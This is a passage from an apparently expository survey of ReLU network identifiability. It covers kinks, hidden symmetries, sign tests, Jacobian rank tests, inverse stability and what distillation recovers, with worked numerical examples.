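In a network with one hidden layer, the jump is constant along each line. Here it changes along the horizontal axis, because a₂ acts on the output first through b₂ alone, then through both second-layer neurons, then through b₁ alone. Rescaling a hidden neuron leaves every jump unchanged because the scaling factor cancels in the formula, and reordering the neurons doesn't change the jumps either. Computing the jumps from the file therefore gives the same result as measuring them by queries.

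### Hidden pieces and the order of layers

A jump can also be zero, in which case the function has no kink along that piece of the bent hyperplane. This happens if every neuron in some later layer is inactive there. Grillo and Montúfar prove that for generic weights this is the only way a piece can be hidden. They also prove that at most one of the four pieces that meet at a visible crossing can be hidden.

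This is enough to tell which layer comes first. If all four pieces are visible at a crossing between neurons from different layers, exactly two line up, and those belong to the earlier neuron. If only three are visible, the missing piece belongs to the earlier neuron, and the function is constant on both sides of the gap. The earlier neuron's other piece is then the only visible one that doesn't border such a region.

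Grillo and Montúfar record the results in a dependency graph, with an arrow from the earlier neuron to the later one for each such crossing. In q, a₂ has arrows to b₁ and b₂, but a₁ has none because the vertical axis doesn't cross either of the bent hyperplanes. A chain of arrows through five neurons means that any generic network with the same function has at least five hidden layers. Grillo and Montúfar use such chains to prove that, if the input and hidden layers have width at least two, some open set of weights gives functions that no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is. Inferring depth this way requires generic weights, because *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with one hidden layer and a network with two that compute the same function.

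### From kinks to uniqueness theorems

For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval proved that some bounded set of inputs contains enough kinks to determine the weights if and only if the network has no proportional neurons and no cancelling groups of neurons. Almost every weight setting meets both conditions. The function then also determines the number of hidden neurons, provided the networks it is compared with have no proportional or disconnected neurons.

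In deeper networks, a later layer can hide kinks, and bent hyperplanes whose crossing would reveal a weight may never meet. The theorems handle these problems differently. Phuong and Lampert's 2020 theorem covers architectures whose layers never widen and whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons. It shows that some open set of weights is identifiable among generic weights, even if one knows the function only on a bounded open set of inputs. (Rolnick and Kording describe the theorem as covering every architecture, but Grillo and Montúfar, like Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, limit it to layers that never widen.) To keep kinks visible, Phuong and Lampert use layers they call transparent, in which every input under consideration activates at least one neuron.

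Rolnick and Kording allowed layers of any width but made stronger assumptions about the kinks. They assumed that neighbouring regions have different slopes and that the bent hyperplanes of any two connected neurons cross. Under these assumptions, they concluded that the boundaries between regions determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and scaling, except on a set of measure zero.

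Grillo and Montúfar interpret this result more narrowly. They read the argument as comparing a network only with others that meet the same geometric assumptions, so it doesn't exclude an alternative whose kinks are partly hidden or fail to cross. They say it also doesn't determine on which side each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. They cite an example of this second ambiguity by Ramakrishnan (2026), which the rank condition in their own definition of generic weights rules out.

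The crossing condition is demanding, and even the small network q fails it. The weight from a₁ to b₁ is 1, but their bent hyperplanes never meet. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, q also fails Phuong and Lampert's conditions, which need arrows from at least two different neurons. Their own theorem does apply to it. They require four things of every hidden layer:

- The weight matrix has full row rank, which means that the layer is no wider than the one before.
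- Every neuron switches somewhere inside the region that the known inputs reach.
- Later layers do not cancel a neuron's kink at any point the known inputs reach.
- The kinks from later layers do not contain a complete flat hyperplane within that region.

The last condition makes it possible to recognize the first layer, because only its kinks are complete hyperplanes. The proof recovers that layer, passes the inputs through it and treats its outputs as the inputs of a smaller network. In the coordinates (a₁, a₂), b₁'s bent hyperplane becomes the straight line a₁ − a₂ = 1, so one can recover the second layer the same way. q is not generic in Grillo and Montúfar's sense, because the effects of a₁ through b₁ and b₂ cancel when both are active. The method still works for q because this cancellation happens only at inputs with x₁ > 1, away from a₁'s kink.

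The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues requires knowing the function only on a set of inputs that meets its conditions. If two networks agree on that set and both satisfy all four conditions, their weights are equivalent, so the networks agree everywhere. The set must contain a whole region, because finitely many inputs cannot satisfy the second condition. An investigator could check whether the weights in the file satisfy the conditions, but would not know whether every other weight setting that might compute the same function does too.

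Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), used the geometry of crossings to calculate functional dimension. They considered architectures whose input has width at least two and whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input, as Grillo and Montúfar report. For these architectures, they constructed weights whose bent hyperplanes cross as Rolnick and Kording require, and concluded that the functional dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar think the construction has a gap, because a later layer may be inactive around a crossing, and the crossing then leaves no kink in the network's output. They illustrate this with a small network whose layers all have width two, but their own theorem confirms the dimension count.

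| Result | Architecture | Weights covered | What the function fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Gribonval | One hidden layer | No proportional neurons and no cancelling groups | The weights, among all settings |
| Phuong and Lampert | Layers never widen, widths at least two | Some open set | The weights, among generic settings |
| Rolnick and Kording | Any fully connected | All kinks visible, and connected neurons' kinks cross | The weights, among settings that meet the same conditions, except for the active sides in the last hidden layer |
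| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Layers never widen before the output | Those meeting the four conditions | The weights, among settings that meet the same conditions |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input | Some open set | As many independent directions as there are weights, minus one per hidden neuron |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least two | Some open set | The weights, among all settings, and the same number of directions |

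### An open set of identifiable weights

Of the theorems for deep networks, Grillo and Montúfar's (May 2026) has the strongest conclusion. If the input and hidden layers have width at least two, some open set of weights is identifiable among all weight settings of the architecture. The output layer can have any width, and hidden layers can widen or narrow.

The proof builds such weights one layer at a time. The first layer's neurons get nearly parallel hyperplanes that cut a chosen region of inputs into slabs without crossing inside it. Their active sides are arranged so that at least one neuron is active everywhere in the region. If we take one point on each of the n hyperplanes, the layer's outputs at these points are linearly independent, so exactly one hyperplane in the space of outputs passes through all of them. The second layer's neurons use slightly different copies of this hyperplane,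 so each of their bent hyperplanes crosses every hyperplane of the first layer. The construction then repeats inside one of the slabs for the third layer, and so on.

No layer is completely inactive in the region, so all the crossings are visible, and they persist under any sufficiently small change to the weights. This gives an open set of weights that are identifiable among generic weights. Grillo and Montúfar exclude the non-generic alternatives by comparing dimensions. Non-generic weights form a set of lower dimension, and so do the functions they compute, so those functions can't include every function computed by weights in the open set. An open set still remains after removing the weights whose functions can also be computed by non-generic weights.

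The argument requires a width of at least two because everything after a layer with a single neuron depends only on that neuron's output. Later neurons switch at particular values of that output, so their hyperplanes can't cross as the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable weights.

The theorem also shows that the functional dimension of every architecture it covers equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and ten outputs has 109,386 weights and 192 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 109,194. At weight settings that reach this dimension, small changes in more than 99.8% of the independent directions alter the function.

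But a trained classifier may not have one of those settings. The "most" in the title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't imply that most weights are identifiable. Weights drawn from a normal distribution have a positive probability of landing in any open set, but in 109,386 dimensions that probability could be too small to matter. The proof uses weights that make the neurons in every layer nearly parallel, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such weights. Grillo and Montúfar leave the size of the identifiable set as an open question, and prove that many of the same architectures also have an open set of weights that are not identifiable.

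For polynomial networks, proving identifiability on one open set of weights would have been enough, because if one generic weight setting is identifiable, so are all the others. This isn't true of ReLU networks, because the inequalities that determine which neurons are active divide the space of weights into parts where the function can depend on the weights in different ways.

An investigator therefore has to examine the particular weights in the file, for example by computing the matrix of derivatives at many inputs and finding its rank. If the rank for the digit classifier reaches 109,194, no nearby weights except rescalings compute the same function. A lower rank is harder to interpret, because different inputs might raise it. Even full rank is evidence only of local identifiability.

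## Where ReLU weights are not fixed by the function

The digit classifier's rank can fall short of 109,194 for several reasons, and each leaves different weights undetermined. Hidden symmetries are weight changes that preserve a ReLU network's function but are neither reorderings nor rescalings of its neurons. Some involve a single useless neuron, while others depend on how several layers interact.

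### Useless and duplicate neurons

A neuron in the first hidden layer is active for some inputs unless its incoming weights are all zero. Neurons in later layers receive the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If such a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, it is never active. Its incoming weights and bias could then have any other negative values, and its outgoing weights could have any values, without changing the network's function.

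A dead neuron in the digit classifier's second hidden layer has 128 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights, for a total of 139 parameters. One direction of change only rescales the neuron, which leaves 138 other free directions. Querying the network cannot recover the values of these parameters, though they may still contain traces of training.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, lists three kinds of removable neurons in ReLU networks with one hidden layer: those with no outgoing weights, those with a constant output, and duplicates. For example, one can remove a constant neuron with a bias of 3 and an outgoing weight of −1 by lowering the output bias by 3. Sussmann's list for tanh networks is much the same.

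Duplicate neurons, whose incoming weights and biases agree up to a positive factor, can split their combined contribution in any way without changing the function. If one neuron makes the whole contribution, the other has an outgoing weight of zero, and its incoming weights can take any value. A network with two identical neurons can therefore compute the same function as one with a working neuron and an idle neuron whose incoming weights are unrelated to the first's.

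### Reversing several neurons at once

One could remove a neuron in each of these cases without changing the function. Ramakrishnan proves that networks with one hidden layer have only one other kind of hidden symmetry, which comes from changing the signs of several neurons' incoming weights and biases. For each neuron, this changes the output by a linear term. If these terms add up to a constant, adjusting the output bias restores the original function.

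Ramakrishnan gives an example with three neurons, whose incoming weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and whose outgoing weights are all 1:

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 10

Reversing all three neurons lowers the output by (x₁ + 1) + (x₂ + 1) + (−x₁ − x₂ + 2), which is 4 at every input. Raising the output bias by 4 therefore restores the function:

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 6

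At (3, 0), the first version gives 4 + 1 + 0 − 10 = −5 and the second gives 0 + 0 + 1 − 6 = −5. The output bias is an invariant statistic because reordering or rescaling hidden neurons never changes it, but the function p does not determine whether the bias is −10 or −6.

The example refutes a lemma used in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) to rule out hidden symmetries from the geometry of the kinks. The kinks of p meet the lemma's conditions, but they don't determine which side each neuron is active on. This ambiguity depends on an exact cancellation, so almost any small change to the weights removes it. Ramakrishnan proves that in networks with one hidden layer, weights without hidden symmetries lie arbitrarily close to every weight setting.

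### Always-active neurons

In later layers, reversing a neuron doesn't require an exact cancellation. A neuron there whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is always active, so it acts as a linear function and can absorb the linear term that a reversal leaves behind. For example, if a₁ and a₂ are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, and so never negative, then

ReLU(a₁ − a₂) + ReLU(3a₁ + 4a₂) = ReLU(a₂ − a₁) + ReLU(4a₁ + 3a₂)

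Both sides equal 11 at (2, 1) and at (1, 2). Small changes to the weights on the left don't remove the ambiguity, because the always-active neuron on the right can change to match.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out when this is possible for generic weights in a layer with no removable neurons. Suppose r of the layer's neurons are always active. If r is smaller than both the number of inputs to the layer and the number of outputs, no other neuron can be reversed. If r equals the number of inputs and there are at least as many outputs, one can reverse any combination of the other neurons.

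The weights and biases of always-active neurons can also vary continuously without changing the function. Raising one neuron's bias adds a constant to its output, which the next layer's biases can cancel. A multiple of one always-active neuron can also be added to another. Suppose ReLU(a₁ + 2a₂ + 1) feeds one network output and ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ + 1) feeds another. Adding half of the second neuron's weights and bias to those of the first turns the first into ReLU(2a₁ + 2.5a₂ + 1.5). Subtracting half of the second neuron's output from the first network output then restores the function. Any positive fraction would work in place of a half.

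In general, the function depends on the product of the neurons' outgoing and incoming weight matrices, not on each matrix separately. If the number of neurons, r, is smaller than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues count r² free directions beyond rescaling, of which r² − r come from mixing the neurons and r from their biases.

### Kinks that a later layer hides

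If every second-layer neuron is inactive along the whole of a first-layer neuron's line, the function has no kink there and the line can move. Let a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the second layer compute

ReLU(2a₁ − a₂ − 2) and ReLU(a₁ − 3a₂ − 3)

Neither of these neurons is active unless x₁ is greater than 1, so one cannot tell from the function that a₁ switches on at x₁ = 0. Replacing a₁ with ReLU(x₁ + 1) and changing both second-layer biases to −4 would leave the function unchanged. At (5, 0), for example, the second layer outputs 8 and 2 either way. a₁ could switch on at any value of x₁ up to 1, provided the second-layer biases change to match.

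Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a first-layer line can move in this way if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from that first-layer neuron, no other positive weights and no positive bias. When the second layer has at least two neurons, the line can shift but not turn. Where a₁ is the only active first-layer neuron, the second-layer neurons' kinks are parallel, and their direction determines that of the hidden line.

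If the second layer has only one neuron, the hidden line can turn as well. The neuron b₁ from the small network q is an example:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

Both sides have a kink along the same bent line, and both equal 2 at (4, 1) and at (3, −2). On the left, the first-layer neurons switch on or off along the two axes. On the right, one neuron switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ instead, and the other switches along the same axis as before but is active on the opposite side of it.

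### A sign test for networks with a narrow first layer

Gegenfurtner and colleagues study three-layer bottleneck networks, which have two hidden layers and an output layer, with the first hidden layer no wider than the input. For a generic weight setting of such a network, they describe every other generic setting that computes the same function. The first layer can output every combination of non-negative numbers, so the signs of the weights determine whether a second-layer neuron ever switches between active and inactive.

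The description relies on a theorem about which first-layer lines the function determines. If some second-layer neuron is active at one or more points of a first-layer line, then every generic weight setting with the same function also has that line in its first layer. The main case in the proof is when a second-layer neuron is active on part of the line and inactive on the rest. The neuron's kink then crosses the line and bends there, so the line must belong to the first layer.

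If the first hidden layer of a bottleneck network has at least two neurons, generic weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while its other weights and its bias are negative, so that neuron's line is hidden.

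The supporting proofs compare generic weight settings only with each other, so weights that pass this test are identifiable among generic weights.

Only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases matter. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give bounds on the share of weight settings that pass, but one can also count the sign patterns exactly. If the hidden layers have widths n₁ and n₂ and every sign is equally likely and independent, the share is

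(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁ · 2^(−n₂(n₁ + 1))

This is 53% when both widths are two and 85% when both are five. The digit classifier is also a bottleneck network, since its input has 784 numbers and its first hidden layer has 128 neurons. Only about two in 10³⁷ of its sign patterns fail, so for this architecture almost all weights are identifiable among generic weights. This is a much stronger result than the existence of an open set of identifiable weights.

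Training doesn't choose signs independently, but an investigator can read them from the file. For the digit classifier, this means checking 129 numbers for each of 64 neurons. The result concerns the function on all real inputs, but a neuron with mixed signs might still be inactive for every possible image.

The same description gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic weight settings of a bottleneck architecture compute the same function. The algorithm checks whether the second setting satisfies the equations and inequalities that describe the alternatives to the first. An investigator could use it to recognize a copied model even if the copier had moved hidden lines or mixed always-active neurons. However, because it tests for exact equality, it would miss the copy if further training had changed the function even slightly.

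### Layers wider than the input

If the first hidden layer is wider than the input, its outputs lie on a union of lower-dimensional pieces rather than filling the whole non-negative region. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of activation patterns that an algorithm would have to consider to grow exponentially. Besides dead neurons and kinks that later layers hide, Grigsby and colleagues describe two other mechanisms that can let the weights of such networks vary without changing the function.

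A ReLU network's function may not fix the weight between two neurons in successive layers if they are never active together. With a single input x, let the first layer compute a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x − 1), and let a second-layer neuron compute ReLU(a₂ − 7a₁ − 1). This neuron is active only when x is less than −2, where a₁ is zero, so replacing the 7 with any other positive number would not change the function.

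The other mechanism is a linear relation between first-layer outputs that holds wherever a second-layer neuron is active. For example, if a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x + 1), the neuron ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 5) is active only when x is greater than 2. There a₂ equals a₁ + 1, so ReLU(2a₁ − 4) and ReLU(2a₂ − 6) give the same output as the original neuron, as does any neuron whose weights and bias are a weighted average of theirs.

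If a second-layer neuron is active only where all n first-layer neurons are active, the function determines only d + 1 numbers from its n incoming weights and bias, a slope for each of the d inputs and a constant. The weights and bias can therefore change in n − d independent directions without changing the function.

### Ambiguities that no pair of layers reveals

For generic polynomial networks, one can establish identifiability by examining each pair of successive layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this doesn't work for ReLU networks. If a network has three hidden layers and neither of the first two is wider than the layer before it, some weights are identifiable in each pair of successive hidden layers but not in all three together.

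This can happen because an earlier layer limits the inputs that a later one receives. Let a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the next two layers compute

b₁ = ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − a₂ − 1)

c₁ = ReLU(b₁ − b₂ − 2) and c₂ = ReLU(−b₁ + 2b₂ + 1)

Both pairs of layers pass the sign test. In the second and third layers alone, a₁ and a₂ can be any real numbers. At (−3, 0), for example, b₁ is 4, b₂ is 0 and c₁ is 2. In the whole network, a₁ and a₂ are never negative, so b₁ is at most 1 and c₁ is always 0. The weights of c₁ can therefore vary without changing the network's function, and this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the other weights.

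According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, some symmetries span at least three layers and can involve large subnetworks. The paper identifies which symmetries are enough to connect every pair of ReLU networks that compute the same function.

### Minimal networks with free weights

Removing redundant neurons first would avoid these problems in a tanh network, but not in every ReLU network. Grillo and Montúfar call weights minimal if no architecture with the same depth and narrower hidden layers can compute the same function. They construct an open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, with width at least four in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output.

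The construction starts with identifiable weights for all the hidden layers except the last. In the last hidden layer, all but two of the neurons have kinks that cross those of the layer before. The remaining two have positive incoming weights and biases, so they are always active. As in the earlier example, an invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix these two neurons without changing the function. The matrix has four degrees of freedom, two of which only rescale the neurons, so two continuous degrees of freedom remain.

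Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that the weights are minimal. By their count, this family of functions has two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing any hidden neuron shrinks that set by at least three dimensions, so narrower networks can't compute most functions in the family.

The count leaves out the biases of the two always-active neurons, which can change if the output biases compensate. Including this freedom brings the total to four free directions, matching the r² of Gegenfurtner and colleagues. The comparison still works if every layer has width at least three, because removing a hidden neuron then reduces the dimension by at least six.

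### How common hidden symmetries are

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often hidden symmetries occur in networks with random weights. For each architecture, they generated 5,000 networks with one output and the same width for the input and all hidden layers. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance two divided by the number of incoming weights, which is the usual initialization for ReLU networks, and the biases from a normal distribution with variance 0.01.

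They estimated each network's functional dimension from the rank of its matrix of derivatives at random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the maximum possible functional dimension. For example, a network with three hidden layers of width five has 95 weights and 15 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is at most 80 and they used 8,000 inputs. The measured columns below give the share of networks that reached the maximum.

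| Width | Two hidden layers, from the sign test | Three hidden layers, measured | Five hidden layers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 99.95% | 66% | 5% |

The measurements don't test quite the same property as the sign test. The random inputs may have missed small regions where some neuron matters, so the true shares may be higher. But a network with full rank may still have distant weights that compute the same function, as p does. Even so, the measured shares fall steeply with depth. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that activity varies more between neurons in deeper networks, which makes dead neurons and hidden kinks more likely. In wider networks with more inputs, the kinks of neighbouring layers are more likely to cross.

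With the input fixed at five numbers, widening only the hidden layers slightly reduced the share of networks with full functional dimension. This may be partly because layers wider than the input have extra freedom.

In the architectures where many networks reached the maximum functional dimension, the other networks clustered at values about one layer width apart. This puzzled Grigsby and colleagues, who expected a dead neuron to lower the dimension by twice the width and a pair of neurons that are never active together to lower it by one. But a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so if it is dead, the dimension falls by the width plus one, which could explain the spacing.

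All these networks had random weights, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work. They expect low functional dimension to make the loss flatter around a weight setting, because the weights can move in more directions without changing the function. If training favours flat regions, as some research suggests, trained networks could have more hidden symmetries than the random ones in the table.

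## What finite or approximate behaviour determines

The uniqueness theorems apply to networks that compute exactly the same function, whereas queries give finitely many outputs of limited precision. A finite sample can still be enough to determine whether nearby weights would give the same outputs. Limited precision is a harder problem, because two networks can have almost identical outputs even when their weights differ greatly in ways that no symmetry explains.

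### A rank test for a finite sample

Weights are locally identifiable from a sample of inputs if every sufficiently close weight setting that gives the same outputs on the sample is a positive rescaling of them. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, gave a test of this property that works for any finite sample:

1. For each hidden neuron, hold the largest outgoing weight fixed. This removes the freedom to rescale the neuron.
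2. At each input in the sample, compute the derivative of every output with respect to every other weight and bias. Ordinary backpropagation does this.
3. Arrange the derivatives in a matrix (the Jacobian), with a row for each output at each input and a column for each weight that can vary.
4. Compute the rank. If it equals the number of columns, the weights are locally identifiable from the sample.

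The test assumes that every neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight or bias. It also assumes that tiny weight changes don't switch any neuron on or off at the sample inputs.

For the earlier network f(x₁, x₂) = 8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5, fixing the outgoing weights 8 and −3 leaves seven columns: three for each neuron's incoming weights and bias, and one for the output bias. Seven well-chosen inputs are enough:

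| Input | Active neuron | Output | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | Neither | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (0, 2) | First | 29 | 0, 16, 8, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (0, 3) | First | 45 | 0, 24, 8, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (−1, 2) | First | 21 | −8, 16, 8, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Second | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −3, 1 |
| (1, −1) | Second | −7 | 0, 0, 0, −3, 3, −3, 1 |
| (0, −1) | Second | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, −3, 1 |

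The rank is seven. The first output gives the output bias, 5. Subtracting it from the next three outputs leaves 24, 40 and 16, which determine the first neuron's two incoming weights and bias. The last three outputs do the same for the second neuron. This calculation assumes that we know which neurons are active at each input. A small enough change to the weights leaves the same neurons active, but a larger one can change which are active, so the seven outputs are only shown to determine the weights among nearby alternatives.

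The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. Wherever both neurons are active, f equals 2x₁ + 19x₂ − 6, so outputs from that region can determine only those three coefficients, and the rank would not exceed three however many inputs were used.

If the rank is less than full, a second matrix can sometimes confirm that the weights are undetermined. It has a row for each input and a column for each path through the network, including paths that start at a bias. An entry is zero if any neuron on the path is inactive for that input. Otherwise it is the input value at the start of the path, or one if the path starts at a bias. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues multiply this matrix's rank by the number of outputs. If the result equals the first rank, the weights are not locally identifiable from the sample. If the result is larger, the test is inconclusive.

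The digit classifier has 109,194 free weights and each image gives ten outputs, so passing the test takes at least 10,920 images. The second matrix would have about 6.4 million columns, and the researchers leave open how to compute it efficiently. It is also unknown to what extent finite samples can rule out distant weights, a question Stock and Gribonval leave open even for networks with one hidden layer.

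The rank also ignores the size of each effect. If f's first outgoing weight were 0.00001 instead of 8, the rank would still be seven. But raising that neuron's second incoming weight by 1 would change the outputs in the table by at most 0.00003, and outputs rounded to three decimals would probably not show it. (Some weights in the deeper attention layers of a transformer can have similarly faint effects.)

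### Inverse stability

Small changes to a network's weights cause only small changes to its outputs on a bounded set of inputs. Inverse stability is the converse property that if two functions are nearly equal, some weights for the second lie close to the given weights for the first. The definition allows any weights that compute the second function, so symmetries can't inflate the distance.

ReLU networks don't have this property in general. Consider the function

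u(x) = k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x − 1/k²)

It is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope k until x = 1/k², and then stays at 1/k. As k grows, u approaches the zero function, which a network with all its weights at zero computes. But the weights of u move ever further from zero:

| k | Largest output | Width of the slope | Sum of absolute path products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 200 |
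| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2,000 |

Rescaling can't prevent this, because it doesn't change the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which is k or −k. Even if we rescale the two weights to equal size, each has size √k.

The same construction can change an invariant statistic of another network. Suppose f has two spare hidden neurons whose weights are all zero. Using them to add u(x₁) with k = 100 changes no output by more than 0.01, but it raises the sum of absolute path products from 33 to 233. Approximate outputs can't distinguish these two values, though exact knowledge of the new function would still determine that its sum is 233, because its four kinks require four neurons and the jump at each kink fixes the size of one neuron's products.

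Approximate outputs give a lower bound on the sum of the absolute values of the weight products along paths from x₂. The output of f rises by 16 between (0, 2) and (0, 3), so this sum must be at least 16. Approximate outputs give no upper bound if the network may have two spare neurons, because a large enough k makes the added function smaller than any given tolerance. Someone with the weight file can compute the sum exactly.

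Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that inverse stability fails far more widely. Their theorem covers networks of any depth with one output and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. It allows any activation function whose slope is bounded and whose graph is not a straight line, and any bounded set of inputs that contains an open region. Every such architecture has a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere on the input set, while the largest weight grows without limit whichever weights are used to represent those functions. The proof constructs functions with small values and steep slopes, and steep slopes require large weights.

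The theorem applies to tanh as well as to ReLU, so even for an irreducible tanh network, a close approximation to the function may leave the weights largely undetermined.

### Comparing slopes as well as values

The function u is close to zero in value but not in slope. Under the Sobolev norm, the distance between two functions is the largest difference in either their values or their slopes. By this measure, u is at distance k from zero, so the two no longer count as nearly equal.

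However, the slope is difficult to measure by queries, because both queries need to land on the sloping part, which is 0.0001 wide for k = 100. A random input between −1 and 1 has a one in 20,000 chance of landing there. The two outputs also differ by less than 0.01, so attacks that locate kinks from differences in slope need precise outputs.

Even perfect knowledge of the slopes is not always enough. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, found several cases in which functions have nearly equal slopes but distant weights. One involves duplicate neurons. Compare

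ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.01·ReLU(x₂)

The slopes differ by at most 0.01. But the second function needs a neuron that responds only to x₂, and both neurons in the first network respond only to x₁, so some weight has to change by at least 1.

Limited precision can also leave the weights ambiguous when neurons' linear terms almost cancel. In the earlier example p, these terms cancelled exactly, so reversing all three neurons changed the output only by a constant. Suppose we change the third neuron from ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) to ReLU(−x₁ − 0.999x₂ + 2). The terms no longer cancel exactly, and the function now determines the weights. But if we reverse the three neurons and raise the output bias from −10 to −6, the output changes by only 0.001x₂. Someone who knows the outputs only to within 0.01 could not tell the two networks apart from inputs with |x₂| < 10. To be recoverable at limited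 precision, generic weights must also be far enough from the exceptional set.

Berner and colleagues proved inverse stability for a restricted class of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They require three things:

- For each neuron, the largest incoming weight and the largest outgoing weight have the same absolute value.
- No two neurons have incoming weights in the same direction.
- Every neuron's last two incoming weights are positive, which rules out neurons with opposite directions.

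If the slopes of two such networks differ by at most ε, the second network can be written with weights that each differ from the first network's by at most 4√ε. The square root makes this a weak guarantee. Slopes that agree to within 0.0001 fix the weights only to within 0.04, and fixing them to within 0.001 would require slopes that agree to within about 0.00000006. Some loss of precision is unavoidable with balanced weights, because a neuron that contributes only 0.0001·ReLU(x) to the output has weights of 0.01.

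Adding two inputs fixed at 1 and −1, along with one more neuron, puts a network with biases in this form. But the bound then also requires comparing slopes with respect to these two inputs, which queries to the original network cannot vary. Berner and colleagues left deeper networks to future work.

### Kinks outside the data

As with |x|, restricting the inputs can hide differences between weights even when the outputs are exact. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a simpler example, the function ReLU(x + a) − a. Its kink is at −a, so for every positive a, the function equals x at all inputs from 1 upwards.

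An investigator can check from the file whether something similar happens in the first layer of the digit classifier. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible sum inside a neuron is its bias plus all its positive weights, and the smallest is its bias plus all its negative weights. If the largest sum is negative, the neuron is inactive for every possible image, which leaves its 849 weights undetermined. If the smallest sum is positive, the neuron is always active, and again no possible image reaches its kink. Natural images fill only a small part of the range of possible images, so a neuron may pass this check and still never switch between inactive and active on real data.

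Pixels that never vary also leave weights undetermined. If a corner pixel is zero in every image, the 128 weights that lead from it have no effect on the outputs. Their columns in the Jacobian are all zero, so the rank test fails no matter how many images the sample has.

Those 128 weights could preserve part of the training history. The gradient for each is a multiple of the pixel's value, so if that value was zero throughout training, gradient descent never changed them. The file would still contain their initial values, unless training used weight decay, which would have shrunk them all by the same factor, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps. The model's behaviour on natural images reveals none of this. Queries with a bright corner pixel could reveal the weights, but only up to the scale of each neuron.

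### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student starts from its own initial weights and receives only the teacher's outputs, so whether it ends up with the teacher's weights depends on how tightly those outputs constrain them.

A corollary by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues addresses an ideal case, in which the student and teacher have the same architecture and both satisfy the conditions of their theorem for deep networks on a region that the training inputs cover. The student's average error can then be exactly zero only if its weights match the teacher's up to reordering and rescaling. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* notes a related result for finite samples. If the teacher's outputs on the sample determine the weights globally and training reaches the minimum, the result will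 typically not depend on the optimizer, the number of passes through the data or random choices during training. Apart from the order and scale of the neurons, the student's weights would then contain no evidence of how the developer trained it.

Real distillation departs from this ideal in several ways. The training inputs may not reach the teacher's kinks. Suppose a student of f sees only inputs with coordinates between −4 and 4 at which both of f's neurons are active. It can reproduce f perfectly there with a single working neuron:

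ReLU(2x₁ + 19x₂ + 100) − 106

At (1, 1), both networks output 15. At (1, −1), which is outside the training region, the teacher outputs −7 and the student −23. Nothing in the student's weights corresponds to either of the teacher's neurons.

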